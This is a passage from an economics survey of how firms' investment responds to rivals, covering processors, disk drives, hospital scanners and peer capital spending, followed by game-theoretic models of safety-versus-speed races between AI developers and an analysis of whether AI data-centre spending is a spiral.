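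How a leader reacts as its rival catches up depends on spillovers. If two equal firms learn from each other as much as Intel and AMD appear to have done, the leader innovates less as the follower closes in. It can hope to regain a lost lead, so leading is worth only $75 billion more than trailing by four steps. Without spillovers, the difference is over $300 billion. The leader then innovates more as the follower closes in, until the gap is one step, and a follower that falls seven steps behind gives up.

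Other assumptions could reverse the main result. If spillovers were 40 percent as strong as estimated, two equal firms would innovate 11 percent more than a monopolist. Competition would also increase innovation if new buyers arrived much faster, or if firms ignored that a customer who buys today is unlikely to buy again next quarter. Goettler and Gordon could not observe spillovers directly, so they chose their strength mainly to reproduce the average quality gap between the two firms' processors. The number of firms never changed in their data, so they could not check their prediction against a period without AMD.

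### Disk drives

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied the disk-drive industry, where the number of firms changed, and found that manufacturers that trailed the technological leader innovated more than the leader did. The result held when he controlled for technological opportunity, firms' access to finance and the turnover of firms. It was weaker where there were many entrants or where firms made drives for their own use, as one would expect if rivalry was the cause.

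Lerner's finding that followers innovate more than the leader contradicts models of multi-stage races, in which the leader works harder. It fits Doraszelski's model, in which stored knowledge lets the leader work less. But Lerner measured innovation, not spending. A firm that has just launched a record-breaking disk drive may have little new to launch the following year, even if it ignores its rivals. Followers may also innovate more because copying is cheap.

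Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, built a structural model of the same industry, where about a dozen global manufacturers merged or left until only three remained. They found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, in which an additional rival raises innovation when there are very few firms but makes little difference once there are several.

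In a draft, Igami and Uetake (2016) put the point at which regulators should stop mergers at five or fewer firms. A later version, which Igami presented at a seminar, supports the existing rule of thumb of three or fewer. Lecture notes on *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* explain that such estimates are fragile because there are few firms to study, the technology keeps changing, and the same numbers can be consistent with several equilibria. Igami and Uetake deal with the last problem by having firms move one at a time in random order, which gives the model a single equilibrium.

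Their results concern the number of competitors, which affects prices as well as research. *Offshoring as Process Innovation* (Igami, 2013) comes closer to measuring a response to rivals' investment. It estimates that a drive manufacturer had more to gain from moving production to a lower-cost country when more of its rivals had already moved. That would make the moves strategic complements, unlike cost-cutting research in the standard model without spillovers.

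Igami attributes his result to competitive pressure, but the draft was preliminary. Moving may also have become cheaper for every manufacturer as suppliers gathered in the new locations, and in the model this could look like a response to rivals.

### Hospitals and expensive scanners

A hospital may buy expensive equipment, such as a scanner, to win patients, to get ahead of a rival or to match one. These motives have different implications for complementarity, though people often describe hospitals that make such purchases as being in an arms race.

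Suppose a town has two hospitals. If only one has a scanner, it earns 10 more a year than usual, before paying for the machine, and the other earns 4 less. If both have one, each earns 2 more than usual, before the same cost. A scanner is therefore worth 10 to the first hospital that buys one and 6 to the second, which goes from earning 4 less than usual to earning 2 more. If a scanner costs 5 a year, both hospitals buy one, and each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. Business stealing creates this prisoner's dilemma, in which the purchases are substitutes.

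Rivals also want to be first when their purchases are substitutes. One hospital's purchase makes a scanner less valuable to the other, so a hospital can make its rival wait by buying earlier than it would otherwise want to. Economists call this preemption.

A hospital has reason to match its rival only if a scanner is worth more when the rival has one. If a hospital without a scanner lost 12 to a rival that had one, the second scanner would be worth 14. If a scanner cost 12 a year, neither hospital would buy one alone, but each would buy if it expected the other to, so their purchases would be strategic complements.

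Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, modelled when American hospitals acquired MRI scanners. He inferred profits and costs from differences in purchase dates, local competition and demand, and estimated that competition substantially changed both when hospitals bought scanners and how much they earned. Most of the change came from business stealing rather than preemption, so competition can alter the timing of expensive purchases without much of a race to be first. The split between the two effects does not measure any wish to match rivals, and it depends on the model being right about why hospitals wanted scanners. If a hospital bought one for prestige, for example, the model would overstate the profit it expected.

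### Does capital spending follow that of rivals?

Fast-food chains sometimes show little response to a rival's restaurants when deciding whether to open their own. *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection* (2025) examines, market by market, whether chains' daily decisions to open stores depend on how many restaurants each competitor already has there. McDonald's showed a statistically significant response to Dicos in only 5.3 percent of markets, and Burger King to KFC in 7.4 percent. At the customary 5 percent significance level, about 5 percent of markets would show a response by chance alone. The paper presents these pairs as examples of chains ignoring a competitor, so they may not be typical.

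*Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2021), a much broader study, found that firms in a large majority of sectors invest more in response to investment by others in the same product market. Bustamante and Frésard call this complementarity sizeable. Their 2017 working paper covers 6,592 American companies from 1996 to 2011 and identifies each company's product-market peers by comparing the product descriptions in annual reports.

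Bustamante and Frésard used the location of company headquarters to separate a response to peers from a shared cause. Companies headquartered in the same city tend to invest at similar times, even in unrelated industries, perhaps because people there share information. Suppose a furniture maker in Austin has a competitor in Boston. The instrument for the competitor's investment is the investment of Boston-area companies in unrelated businesses, such as footwear. They excluded companies with direct links to the Austin firm's industry, including its suppliers and customers.

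A rise of one standard deviation in peers' investment, as predicted by this instrument, led the average firm to raise its own by 3.7 percentage points. The average firm's capital expenditure was 36 percent of its existing plant and equipment, so this was an increase of about a tenth. Without the instrument, the same rise was associated with an increase of 4.6 points. The estimates were positive in 61 of 76 industries but statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only 16. These estimates are per standard deviation, so they cannot be used directly as slopes in the formula for a spiral.

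The main threat to the instrument is that news could reach Austin by another route. To check, Bustamante and Frésard replaced each competitor with a random company in the same city but an unrelated business. In 1,000 trials, the average response was almost exactly zero. This makes a direct link less likely, although news relevant only to furniture could still reach both furniture makers.

Firms smaller than their peers responded by about 10 percentage points, while larger firms showed no significant response. The response was also stronger among younger firms, firms with more volatile share prices, and firms in concentrated markets. It was weaker when a firm's products were very similar to its peers', whereas a shared change in demand should have affected the most similar firms most.

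### Learning from a rival

These patterns suggest that firms treat a rival's investment as information. A small firm that knows little about future demand may see a large competitor's new factory as a sign that business will be good and build one too, even though the competitor's factory will take some of its customers.

In the worked example with s = −1, the best response is (A − y)/2, where A is demand and y is the rival's spending. If the rival spends an extra dollar for a reason unrelated to demand, the firm cuts its budget by 50 cents. But if the firm is unsure about demand and takes the extra dollar as a sign that A is 3 higher, it raises its budget by (3 − 1)/2, or one dollar, even though the budgets are substitutes.

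Bustamante and Frésard's model has the same structure. The observed response is the sum of a negative strategic effect and a positive learning effect. The strategic effect is negative because a rival's capacity lowers prices. Since the estimated total is positive, they conclude that learning outweighs the strategic effect for the average firm.

Learning changes a firm's *estimate* of its marginal return, whereas strategic complementarity changes the return itself. A firm that already knows what demand will be has nothing to learn from its rival's budget. Learning also doesn't build into a spiral in the same way. If the Boston firm knows that the Austin firm is merely copying it, it learns nothing about demand from the Austin firm's new factory, which therefore gives it no reason to build another.

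To test whether complementarity could explain their results, Bustamante and Frésard divided firms using Sundaram and colleagues' measure. The response was positive and significant whether the measure indicated complements or substitutes, and did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is only weak evidence for learning, because shared changes in demand can distort the measure.

A more informative result they cite comes from Leary and Roberts (2014), who used share-price movements specific to individual peers as an instrument for peers' investment and found no effect on a firm's own investment. Bustamante and Frésard argue that a firm learns nothing about its own prospects from such movements, so it has no reason to respond. But if rivals' capacity strongly affected a firm's marginal return, the firm should respond to that capacity no matter why rivals built it. The lack of a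 response therefore suggests that the strategic effect was small, unless the instrument was too weak to detect it.

Firms also respond differently to good news about their industry than to good news about a threatening rival. Ozoguz, Rebello and Wardlaw (2018), in *Information, Competition, and Investment Sensitivity to Peer Stock Prices*, found that a firm typically invests more when its peers' average stock-market valuation is high, but less when the valuations of threatening competitors or industry leaders are high. The negative response was stronger when share prices contained more information about those particular companies.

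### Newer studies of capital spending

Using corporate income tax increases that American states introduced at different times, Bao and Götz (2025) found in *Local peer effects and corporate investment* that firms' investment follows that of their neighbours, but only within the same type of capital. Neighbours' spending on buildings and machinery affects a firm's own spending on them but not its spending on intangible capital such as research, and vice versa. The effects are larger for firms with more reason to learn from others.

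This close match makes a general local boom a less likely explanation, since a boom should raise both types of investment. But neighbouring firms may not be rivals, and a tax increase that leads one to cut investment may also reduce its orders from the others.

*Dynamic Investment and Product Market Rivalry* (Bustamante and Pellegrino, 2026) uses a structural model of nearly all listed American companies from 1995 to 2021. In the model, the more similar two companies' products are, the more one company's capital lowers the marginal return on the other's, so each has reason to cut back when another expands. Even so, the companies would hold 30 percent less capital if they chose it jointly to maximise their combined profits.

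However, the demand formula guarantees that these investments are substitutes, so the data did not establish it. Crouzet, who discussed the paper at a conference, points out that this assumption also determines the direction of the paper's predictions. If the investments were complements, a merger would lead firms to expand their capital instead of reducing it. He adds that there are far too many pairs of firms to estimate each relationship without some such assumption. Among 3,200 firms there are more than five million pairs.

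The model predicts that, after adjusting for a firm's own capital, the firm will be less profitable when companies with similar products hold more capital. In a simple test using 88,863 annual observations, Crouzet found that it was more profitable. Either the investments are complements or similar firms prosper at the same time for a shared reason, and Crouzet concludes that distinguishing between these explanations requires an instrumental variable.

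| Case | Method | Sign of response to rivals | Size or pattern | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors (Goettler and Gordon) | Structural | Negative for AMD's presence | Best processor improves 4.2% more often without AMD | Sensitive to spillovers, and the number of firms never changed |
| Disk-drive technology (Lerner) | Regression | Positive for trailing the leader | Weaker with many entrants | Measures innovation, not budgets |
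| Number of disk-drive makers (Igami and Uetake) | Structural | Positive at first, then flat | Plateau | More rivals also means more price competition |
| Moving disk-drive production (Igami) | Structural | Positive | Gain from moving rises as more rivals move | Preliminary, and moving may have become cheaper |
| MRI scanners (Schmidt-Dengler) | Structural | Not measured | Business stealing outweighs preemption | Depends on the assumed motives |
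| Capital spending by product-market peers (Bustamante and Frésard) | Instrument | Positive | 3.7 points, or about 10%, per standard deviation | Probably reflects learning |
| Capital spending by neighbours (Bao and Götz) | Instrument | Positive | Only within the same type of capital | Neighbours need not be rivals |
| Capital of listed companies (Bustamante and Pellegrino) | Structural | Negative | 30% less capital under a full cartel | The model assumes the sign |

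## Models of racing between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of AI developers who give up safety for speed because finishing first is valuable. Each developer chooses only once, so none can respond to a rival's progress.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms with that preference would stop. Each firm advances at the same steady speed until it chooses to stop permanently. A firm's yearly profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced technology determines the hazard rate of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. This risk comes only from development, so it ends once both firms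 have stopped.

A firm that develops a little longer raises all its future profits by some proportion but risks losing them all. It therefore continues as long as the proportional gain exceeds the hazard rate. For example, it continues if another year's progress would add 30 percent to its profit and the hazard rate is 20 percent a year.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never lowers this proportional gain. From this they derive two bounds on how far the technology advances. The lower bound is how far a firm would take it against a rival that had made no progress, and the upper bound is how far a firm would take it against a rival that had made equal progress and was about to stop.

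The upper bound depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. At that point, a firm whose rival has just stopped has no reason to go on alone, so either firm can end the danger by stopping, and neither gains by continuing. In one of the paper's examples, the bounds are 1.9 and 3.5 years. If better technology did not win a firm a larger share of the market, both firms would stop after one year.

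### Paying in risk and paying in money

A rival's progress can raise the proportional return to a firm's own progress while lowering the return in dollars. In Tullock's contest, a firm's share of the prize is x/(x + y). The cross-partial derivative of the logarithm of that share is

1/(x + y)²

which is positive whether the firm is ahead or behind. With a money cost, the cross-partial has the sign of x − y, as the earlier section on contests showed, so a firm that trails its rival has reason to cut back.

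The difference arises because a dollar costs the same however much the firm expects to win, whereas a risk of disaster costs it a fraction of whatever it expects to win. A rival's progress makes a laggard's next step less valuable, but it reduces what the laggard stands to lose by even more. (Working with logarithms is legitimate here because the choice that maximises a firm's payoff also maximises its logarithm.)

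Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of progress costs a firm one dollar. Alternatively, suppose progress is free but each unit adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard of a disaster that would destroy the prize. The best responses in each case are as follows.

| Rival's progress | Best response if progress costs money | Best response if progress costs risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 17 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 |
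| 49 | 21 | 31 |
| 100 | 0 | 37 |

Equal firms each settle at 25, whether progress costs money or requires taking more risk. From that point, a small increase by a rival leaves the firm's best response unchanged if progress costs money, but raises it by one-third of the rival's increase if progress requires risk. If the rival reaches 100, the firm drops out in the first case and pushes further in the second.

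The same reversal occurs with cost-cutting research, which is a strategic substitute in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when there are no spillovers. Fudenberg and Koh use a similar market as an example. Suppose the price is 5 minus total output and both firms have a unit cost of 1. If the rival cuts its unit cost to 0.8, the other firm's profit falls by 10 percent. That firm's gain from a small cut in its own cost falls by 5 percent in dollars but rises by 5 percent as a share of its profit.

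Real developers both spend money and take on risk. They have to buy chips and electricity however dangerous the technology is, and a rival that adds to the shared danger makes that spending less likely to pay off. The argument that a rival's investment spurs one's own is therefore strongest for decisions about speed, such as how long to test a model before training the next, and weaker for decisions about capital budgets. It also applies only to firms that take the danger into account.

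Whether firms keep racing also depends on how long the danger lasts. If a technology stays dangerous after development stops, stopping protects a firm only from a further rise in the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in this case, a severe but constant hazard would not stop the race. A uniformly higher hazard would even prolong it, because firms would have less future profit to protect.

### Slow news and distrust

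The upper bound no longer holds if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25 percent a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The hazard rate is 1 a year, so a disaster would arrive after one year on average. Each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both stop now, and 1.2 times if both race forever.

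Racing forever can be an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If firms learn sooner, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so both overshoot. The overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be one that never stops, and news takes two years on average to arrive. The firms are then certain to race until disaster if each sees less than a 9 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. The threshold is this low because the example assumes extreme danger, with a hazard rate of 1 a year. At a rate of 0.6, the same formulas give a threshold of 38 percent.

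Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make firms more likely to race. If each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, willing firms can both stop at once when news takes three years to arrive, but they always race when it takes one year. With a one-year delay, a firm loses little by racing until it sees whether its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait to see the other stop, neither does. With a six-month delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow.

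### When firms can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and resume, which the first model rules out. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading technology is ahead of safety. A rival's progress does not change the proportional return to a firm's own progress, so if firms match each other, it is because of how each expects the other to respond.

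Suppose that a firm at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's profit at 40 percent a year. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as a firm at full speed, that the discount rate is 20 percent, and that the hazard rate is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety. If the hazard rate is below 5 percent a year, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 5 and 25 percent, they may race or keep pace with safety. Above 25 percent, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer an equilibrium.

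In the middle range, a firm that slows down alone gains a brief period of safety but loses its lead. It will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same, and the prospect of a renewed race deters both from speeding up again.

Secrecy weakens that deterrent, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. With the numbers above, the firms can keep to the safe pace if new capabilities stay hidden for at most 3.6 years when the hazard rate is 15 percent, and at most four months when it is 6 percent.

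In these models greater danger usually makes restraint easier, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions where rational actors deploy a dangerous technology even though they expect a loss. If a rival is about to deploy anyway, a firm faces the risk of catastrophe whether it goes first or second, so the danger gives it no reason to wait. The models differ on whether one firm's restraint would lead its rival to hold back too.

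### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan's model of three AI laboratories, discussed earlier as a case where rivals do harm without changing one another's best choice, quantifies such a race. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that puts less of its computing power into research reaches that point later, which gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

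Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. With N equal laboratories, each stops speeding up when

V = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

The monthly discount rate is r, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to have. A laboratory that arrives a month earlier gains r because its payoff comes sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N because it is more likely to win. It counts a loss of only V/N because its own work contributes 1/N of the industry's hazard. Comparing the total gain with this loss and multiplying both by N gives the condition.

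If the laboratories chose one common research share to maximise their joint payoff, they would count the whole hazard, and none would improve its odds by hurrying. The condition would then be V = r. In Gan's main scenario, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas 0.25 points would be enough under a common rule. Compared with the common rule, racing shortens the takeoff period from 69 months to 18 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 percent to 75 percent.

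Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing into research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for laboratories to race this fast, and how much a common rule would then change, but it is not evidence that they do race this fast. If Gan instead assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing laboratories' threshold falls from 8.3 to 1.7 points a month.

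The effect attributed to business stealing also depends on the order in which the two forces are removed. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after each laboratory already counts all of the hazard from its own research closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The two forces multiply each other, because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes responds three times as strongly to every reason to hurry as one that counts all of it.

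### Whether rivals follow one laboratory's restraint

Suppose one laboratory slows down slightly, so each rival's chance of winning, p, rises a little above 1/N. If Π is the prize and B is the stake that a laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, a month's head start raises the rival's expected payoff by the proportion

κ·Π·p(1 − p)/(B + Π·p)

A higher p affects this gain in two ways. With three or more laboratories, the rival's odds move closer to even, where a head start changes them most, and this is a reason to speed up. The rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. The second effect is larger, so that rivals follow the restraint, only if

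Π/B > N(N − 2)

The threshold of 3 for three laboratories rises to 8 with four and 15 with five. With two laboratories, any prize is enough. Suppose one of three laboratories shows restraint, which raises a rival's chance of winning from 33 to 40 percent. The rival's proportional gain from a head start then falls by about 5 percent if the prize is six times the stake, and rises by about 3 percent if the prize equals the stake. If B is zero, rivals always follow, as they do for a contest share under proportional risk.

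The rule applies only to small changes from a position where all laboratories are equal. For the main scenario, with a ratio of exactly three, Gan calculated what happens when one laboratory slows down substantially and the other two respond. All three start at 50 percent research, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The third column below shows the risk if the rivals stayed at 50 percent, calculated with Gan's formula for the combined hazard.

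| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if rivals did not respond | Risk with their response | Risk if all three adopted the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 67% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% |

Even if one laboratory almost stops, it achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a rule binding all three would bring. The risk falls by 18 points, of which 14 come from the laboratory's own restraint and only 4 from its rivals' response. Budgets and research shares can be complements over a change this large, yet one laboratory's restraint may still do little to slow the others.

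### More laboratories

In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one hurry more. Two laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into research, three put in 50 percent, and four or five reach the ceiling of 95 percent. Each new laboratory takes on a smaller share of the combined hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from.

Adding a third laboratory more than quadruples each laboratory's research share, but this does not mean that a rival's speed raises the return on a laboratory's own. At the three-laboratory equilibrium, a small change in one laboratory's speed does not change how fast the others choose to go. With four laboratories and the same ratio of prize to stake, if one slowed down, the others would have a reason to speed up.

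Gan's result also depends on the assumptions that each new laboratory brings its own computing power and that the total hazard stays the same, spread over more laboratories. If each laboratory instead had a fixed hazard of its own, the contest's contribution to haste would peak at three laboratories and then decline. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), consider an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources among more developers. According to Gan, they find that this shifts resources towards speed. Their result is closer to the effect of breaking up a laboratory, whereas Gan's is closer to the effect of a new one entering.

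### Jumping ahead or falling back

When AI developers don't face a shared disaster, their choices can follow a different pattern. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates demand for AI models from weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model there loses half of its revenue share within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from rivals.

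In one demand model, a developer's share s rises with the capability of its product, and the gain from a small improvement is proportional to s(1 − s). When three equal developers each have 27 percent of the market and other models have the rest, s(1 − s) is 0.20. If one developer falls slightly behind, its share drops to 14 percent and s(1 − s) falls to 0.12. If it pulls ahead by the same amount, its share rises to 46 percent and s(1 − s) rises to 0.25. A rival's progress therefore lowers the dollar return to a developer's own progress as long as the developer's share is below half. If the cost were a proportional risk of disaster, the rival's progress would instead strengthen the developer's incentive to advance under the same demand.

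Because the return grows as a developer moves ahead, it always does better by either jumping ahead or falling back than by keeping level with rivals. In calculations with the model, a developer slightly behind invests almost nothing, while one slightly ahead keeps up with the advancing frontier.

Zhang and colleagues modelled two developers that decide each month whether to pay for a new release. If a release costs between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, usually a month or two after its rival, and the lead changes with every release. At 4 to 6 percent, each releases once or twice a year. Between 1 and 3 percent, the researchers found no stable pattern.

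The real market fits this only partly. Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, so the revenue lead rarely changed hands. Its new frontier models typically appeared a week after a rival's, but that timing may not be a response to the rival. Comparable models arrive more than once every two weeks, so a gap of about a week would be common even if developers ignored one another.

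### Trading firms that buy AI

Firms that use AI can also gain less from upgrading it when their rivals have advanced AI. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who can pay for more powerful AI to analyse public records. As more of them do, their trades move prices, which then reveal part of the analysis to everyone. In one numerical example, the value of upgrading falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units as advanced AI spreads. In simulated markets where neural networks trade with one another, it falls by 44 percent.

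This spillover makes spending a strategic substitute, because an investor has less reason to buy analysis that it can partly infer from the price. Data on American companies' earnings fit the first step of the argument. Adding current market information, including share prices, reduced the forecasting errors of a simple statistical model by 0.60 percent and those of a richer one by only 0.14 percent. Shimao did not test whether investors spend less on AI when their rivals spend more. The result also does not carry over directly to AI developers, because their rivals cannot infer their research from a market price.

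## Whether spending on AI data centres is a spiral

AI companies are now in the largest investment race of all. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) increased their combined capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

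The latest company results are in line with that projection. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year. Published totals differ because they cover different things. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) calculates a rate of $1 trillion a year by adding Oracle and SpaceX and annualising one quarter.

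Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, written when cloud computing was a $250 billion market, describes spending on AI data centres as a spiral. It argues that a company with no competitors would build slowly, even if it were certain that AI would transform the world. The company would wait for some revenue, see how well its cooling systems worked, and build power plants in the right places. Microsoft, Amazon and Google cannot wait, the essay argues, because "every time Microsoft escalates, Amazon is motivated to escalate to keep up".

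Spending on AI data centres is a spiral only if four things are true. Rivals' spending must hurt a firm that doesn't increase its own, and it must also raise the return on that firm's next dollar of investment. Managers must respond to it, and their response must be large enough to matter. The essay mainly argues for the first condition and assumes that the other three follow from it.

### What a firm loses by standing still

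The best evidence of harm concerns AI models rather than data centres. On OpenRouter, the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, a leading model loses 96 percent of its revenue share within a year, and four-fifths of that loss goes to rivals' newer models. How quickly its share falls depends on what customers use the model for. It halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but does not fall in translation.

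A smaller share of a growing market can still bring in as much money. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than before. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, that model would have earned 67 to 78 percent less. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than a large company with a long contract can.

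Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, show less sign of harm so far. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent in the year to September 2026, according to Microsoft's earnings release *FY27 Q1*. The Chinese news report *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026) says a shortage of computing power has held back Microsoft's AI business for several years. When every cloud company is short of capacity, one company's new data centre mostly serves customers the others would have had to turn away.

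The harm may come later, if those customers stay with the rival once the shortage ends. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, consider the spending partly defensive because a cloud company that holds back risks losing customers and partnerships with AI developers.

### Whether a rival's data centre makes the next one more valuable

Most of the models in earlier sections suggest that spending on AI data centres is not a spiral. Extra capacity lowers the price of computing, so a rival's new data centre makes a firm's next one less profitable. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, a rival's better AI model likewise makes it less profitable for a developer to improve its own, unless that developer already has more than half the market.

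Sequoia Capital's best argument for the opposite view is that land, power and labour are scarce, so if a company does not secure them now, someone else will. Suppose a company will need a site in two years. It can buy the site today for $100 million and spend $20 million to hold it, or it can wait and pay $110 million if rivals hold back and $140 million if they buy heavily. The company should therefore buy now if it expects rivals to buy heavily, and otherwise wait.

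Rivals' purchases then give the company a reason to spend earlier, but not to buy more sites in total. Sequoia Capital describes the debate about capital spending as one about speed, not magnitude. Annual budgets would rise together for a while and then fall, even if no company ended up with more data centres than it would have built anyway. Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. These might reflect a fear of shortages, but a company that simply expected high demand would sign similar contracts.

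### How much position the money buys

A rival's budget is a threat only if money buys better models or more customers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. (The most powerful ones may have taken more, according to a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.)

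That is a small amount of computing compared with what the companies are building. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take 28 million chip-hours and cost about $83 million. Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $78.7 billion, almost a thousand times as much. Most of the new capacity must therefore be for serving customers and running experiments, so a company's budget is weak evidence of the size of its next training run.

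Experiments matter a great deal, though, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

L^0.55 · C^0.45

where L is research labour, including work done by AI, and C is the computing power available for research. Doubling C alone speeds up progress by 37 percent. If AI tools double the amount of effective labour, the next unit of computing power adds 46 percent more progress than before. A laboratory with no rivals would also have reason to buy more chips in that case, because labour and computing power are complementary inputs inside one firm.

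A lead bought with computing power may not last long. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's model seven to ten months later. If the requirement fell threefold a year, as earlier research found, catching up would take about two years. Rapid catch-up makes a lead less valuable, but it also forces a company to keep spending to stay ahead. Neither effect shows whether a company's next dollar earns more when its rivals spend more.

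### What executives say

On their October 2026 earnings calls, executives mostly explained their spending by pointing to customers. Amazon called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. It said that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient but was not possible given the opportunity. Meta said that its Muse AI model needed a lot of computing power for now but would become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company was investing in the infrastructure customers need to build and expand AI applications.

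Amazon's remark is the closest of these to a warning about spending too little. It leaves unclear whether delay would be costly because customers want the capacity now or because a rival would supply it first. An analyst could find out by asking how much Amazon would cut its budget if Microsoft and Google cut theirs.

Anthropic comes somewhat closer to describing a race. In a filing for its planned share sale, which Klein quotes, the company says it is developing its own data centres partly to secure computing power "at the scale necessary for frontier model development". That scale depends on what rivals are doing, since they help set the frontier. But the company also cites the scarcity of computing power and its wish to depend less on cloud companies, neither of which involves competing developers.

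These statements are weak evidence either way. Executives on an earnings call are justifying their budgets to shareholders, who would rather hear about paying customers than fear of a competitor. A company could respond strongly to its rivals without mentioning them.

### Apple's restraint

Apple's capital expenditure did not rise relative to its revenue as other large technology companies' did, which suggests that rivals' spending did not give every such company a reason to spend more. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study of the annual reports of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025, found that the surge in capital spending was limited to fewer than six companies over two years. It also scored how deeply each company had adopted AI, and since 2023 Apple has been the only one of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies without the top score.

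Apple's example shows that a company can be large, rich and close to the AI industry without joining in the heavy spending. It is much weaker evidence about the companies that are spending heavily. Apple earns most of its money from devices and does not rent out computing power, so a new Microsoft data centre takes few of its customers. Amazon and Google compete with Microsoft for customers who rent computing power, and could respond very differently.

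Rivals' spending may also have lowered Apple's budget, as it does for the underdog in a contest. Apple's low budget alone does not show whether the company is discouraged by its rivals' spending or indifferent to it.

### Other reasons for budgets to rise together

The simplest explanation other than a spiral is that demand has grown for all the cloud companies. Microsoft's backlog of contracted business rose 73 percent in a year, to $677 billion. Growth that large would lead cloud companies to build more even if they ignored one another's spending.

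The large cloud companies get some of their demand from the same few customers. Klein notes that OpenAI and Anthropic use more computing power than they supply, and rent it from these companies. If one laboratory orders $10 billion more from each of three cloud companies, all three may build at once without responding to one another. There could still be a spiral among the laboratories, with each renting more because the others do, and this would raise the cloud companies' budgets.

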